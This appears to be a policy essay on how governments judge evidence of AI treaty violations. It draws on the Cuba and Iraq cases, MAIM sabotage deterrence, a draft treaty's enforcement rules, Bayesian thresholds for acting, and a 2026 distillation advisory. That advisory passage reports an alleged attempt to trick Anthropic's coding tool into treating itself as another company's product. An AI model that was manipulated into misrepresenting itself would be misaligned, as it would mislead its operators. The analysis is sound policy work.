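On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and announced a naval blockade on October 22. On October 25 his ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, showed enlarged photographs to the Security Council.

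When Adlai Stevenson showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962, he revealed little about American intelligence methods. The Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 spy plane in 1960 and knew what its cameras could do. Stevenson did not have to mention Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer whose copies of missile manuals had helped American analysts interpret the pictures.

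Outsiders could not easily check these famous photographs. Nobody could buy a satellite image in 1962, and an untrained viewer saw mostly tents, trailers and disturbed earth. The president's brother Robert later wrote that one site looked to him like a field cleared for a farm, and that he had to take the experts' word for it. The Council also had a reason to distrust Stevenson, as the Soviet ambassador reminded him. Eighteen months earlier, he had shown the UN a photograph of a plane supposedly flown by Cuban defectors, which turned out to belong to a CIA operation.

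Stevenson replied that a UN team could inspect the sites. Cuba never let inspectors in, but on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, confirmed that the missiles existed by agreeing to remove them.

The photographs were accurate but incomplete. None proved that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, and American officials learned only decades later that Soviet troops there also had warheads for short-range weapons. If Kennedy had invaded, as some of his advisers wanted, he could have started a nuclear war without expecting one.

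### The case against Iraq

On February 5, 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the same Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build a nuclear one. He used satellite photographs, recordings of intercepted calls, and drawings based on what informants had said. The United States and its allies invaded on March 20. By then, people outside the American government had publicly challenged several parts of the case:

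| Claim | What outsiders could check | What they said before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium | The tubes' dimensions and Iraq's earlier rockets | In autumn 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security reported that experts disagreed; on March 7 the IAEA said it had found no evidence that they were for anything but rockets |
| Trucks at a munitions depot were there to hide chemical weapons | Labelled satellite photographs | The chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said the activity could have been routine |
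| Iraq had germ laboratories on trucks | The alleged sites, but not the informants | Inspectors searched one site three days after the speech and found no laboratories |
| A British dossier that Powell praised described how Iraq hid its weapons | The dossier's text | Glen Rangwala, a lecturer at Cambridge, found that its authors had copied much of it from a postgraduate student's article |

The IAEA also told the Council on March 7 that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The main informant on the mobile laboratories later admitted that he had made them up.

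Stevenson claimed that certain objects were at particular places, and visitors could have confirmed this. Powell's photographs showed real buildings and trucks, but his conclusions depended on what was inside them, and often on the word of people nobody else could question. An accusation about what a data center's chips are computing would have the same weakness.

Iraq also shows that independent experts can be right and still fail to prevent an attack. They were right about several of the claims and said so before the invasion, but the United States went ahead without Security Council authorisation.

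### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals for controlling AI depend on governments acting against each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival either gain a monopoly on superintelligence or risk losing control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

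A government would escalate in steps, first spying on developers and then secretly damaging their training runs. Next it could openly attack a data center's computers or power supply over the internet. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

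In their account, a project can expect sabotage if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. That is a very low standard of proof, because the belief need not be correct and the rival need not show its evidence. A rival that acts in secret also doesn't have to persuade others, and the victim may not realise that anyone interfered, because training runs often give poor results for ordinary reasons.

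Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to have better evidence than espionage alone can provide. They think governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that inspections would make them less likely to attack a data center that merely runs consumer services. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. They call this idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI inspector.

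*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Poor visibility could lead a government to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if developers became good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of a physical attack would be left, and a standoff that relied on missiles would be dangerously unstable.

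### Enforcement in the draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted sets out a more detailed procedure. A country can raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Inspectors can visit a suspected site if there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activities and the treaty's Executive Council agrees. The accused country must then let them in within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

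Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes, require "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. They must be proportionate and a last resort, and other measures such as sanctions must come first except in emergencies. The articles on inspections and Protective Actions do not specify how strong credible information or credible evidence must be.

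The procedure is stricter for inspections than for attacks. The Council would decide on inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. But a single country could launch a Protective Action without the Council's approval, subject to the Council's review afterwards. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. A country that could not get an inspection might therefore find it easier to attack.

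Scher and colleagues allow quick action because they fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, and a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips could pass the draft's training limit in about three hours. They also argue that no treaty can stop a country from defending itself. But the draft would be safer if it required the attacker to give the Council its evidence, in confidence if necessary, before any strike that could wait.

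### How sure a government should be

Even a good indicator produces mostly false accusations when violations are rare. Suppose that a country has 1,000 large data centers and 1% of them secretly break an agreement. An indicator, such as an unusual pattern of power use, appears at 90% of the violators and at 5% of the others. The chance that a site with the indicator is innocent is:

P(innocent, given the indicator) = (1 − p) × f ÷ [(1 − p) × f + p × d]

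Here p is the share of sites that break the rules, f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. The indicator would appear at 9 violators and about 50 innocent sites, so about 85% of accused sites would be innocent.

More evidence helps a lot if it is independent. A second independent indicator of the same quality lowers the chance that a site is innocent to 23%, and a third lowers it to 1.7%. But if half of the innocent sites that show the first indicator also show the second, for example because the same kind of ordinary computing causes both, the chance of innocence after two indicators is still 75%.

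The starting assumption matters just as much. An official who already thinks a site is 50% likely to be guilty would be 95% sure after one indicator. Something similar happened with Iraq, which had hidden a nuclear program before 1991. Many analysts therefore expected it to be hiding one again and read ambiguous evidence as a sign of one.

How sure a government should be depends on what it would do next. In a simple model, acting makes sense if:

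P(guilty) > C ÷ (C + B)

C is the harm that the action would do if the site were innocent. B is the extra harm that it would prevent if the site were guilty, compared with the next milder response. With invented values, the required confidence rises steeply:

| Response | Harm if innocent (C) | Extra harm prevented if guilty (B) | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry or inspection | 1 | 10 | 9% |
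| Sanctions | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Military strike | 990 | 10 | 99% |

One indicator gives a 15% chance of guilt, which would justify an inquiry. Two independent indicators give 77%, which would just about justify sanctions, and even three give 98.3%, which would not quite justify a strike. Sanctions are easier to lift than a strike is to undo, but they still harm people, and the accused may retaliate.

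Someone who believes the site could end humanity would object that B is too low. If a strike prevented 10,000 units of harm instead of 10, the required confidence would fall from 99% to 9%, no higher than for an inquiry. The size of B is probably the main disagreement about force. However, B should include only the harm that a strike would prevent and an inspection or cutting the site's power would not, and C should include the risk of nuclear war. A government that ignores both conditions can use the formula to justify attacking almost anyone.

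### The distillation advisory

No government has publicly accused another of breaking an AI treaty of this kind, because none is in force. When Iran struck Amazon's data centers in March 2026, it was already at war and said only that the company supported the US military. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors have to prove their allegations in court. The closest example is one government publicly accusing another country's AI developers over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

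Companies made the first accusations. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been victims of copying. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

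In September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, jointly issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. It describes distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used middlemen to get around American companies' restrictions on users in China. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

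The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills that the companies allegedly copied, but not the accounts, the queries or the intelligence behind the claims. Publishing those details could help the companies avoid detection, so the agencies also face the disclosure dilemma. Most of the evidence probably comes from the logs of American AI companies, which compete with the accused companies.

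Outsiders can still check some of the advisory against public information, and one part conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates they give for the copying would still be wrong.

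The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and reuse. These two problems suggest that the agencies combined material from several sources without checking it carefully. That doesn't show the companies are innocent, but it is a good reason to want more proof before imposing sanctions.

China's commerce ministry replied that the allegations were groundless and lacked a legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry as calling distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. But its general defense of distillation does not answer the claims about fraudulent accounts and getting around restrictions.

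For now the advisory mainly tells American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The evidence is good enough to close an account, because the company can see its own logs and can reopen the account if it was wrong. Sanctions on all six firms would need stronger evidence. An outside body could examine the logs in confidence, but the American government may act before that happens. An analyst told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that such beliefs increasingly shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

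### Whether public evidence restrains governments

Public evidence restrains a government most when that government needs others to agree. Countries that can check an accusation themselves can refuse to join sanctions, and legislators can ask better questions. Public evidence does much less to stop a powerful country from acting alone, and it does nothing to stop secret sabotage.

Public evidence can also make a weak case more persuasive. A photograph of a huge data center is impressive, and people who see that the building is real may also believe an unproven claim about the model inside it. Powell's photographs had this advantage over a written summary. Intelligence laundering can make such a case look even stronger. Researchers can make their work harder to misuse by stating what their images do not show, but they can't stop an official from omitting those statements.

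Publication can also leave leaders less time to think. Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for six days before he announced the blockade of Cuba. Many of them first favoured an air strike, and Kennedy said afterwards that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. Today a graduate student using commercial satellite images might find such missiles before a government does and publish the images the same day.

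If researchers warned the body that enforces an agreement a few days before publishing, the warning would leave time to request an inspection before politicians committed themselves in public. It would also give a government that preferred a strike time to prepare one.
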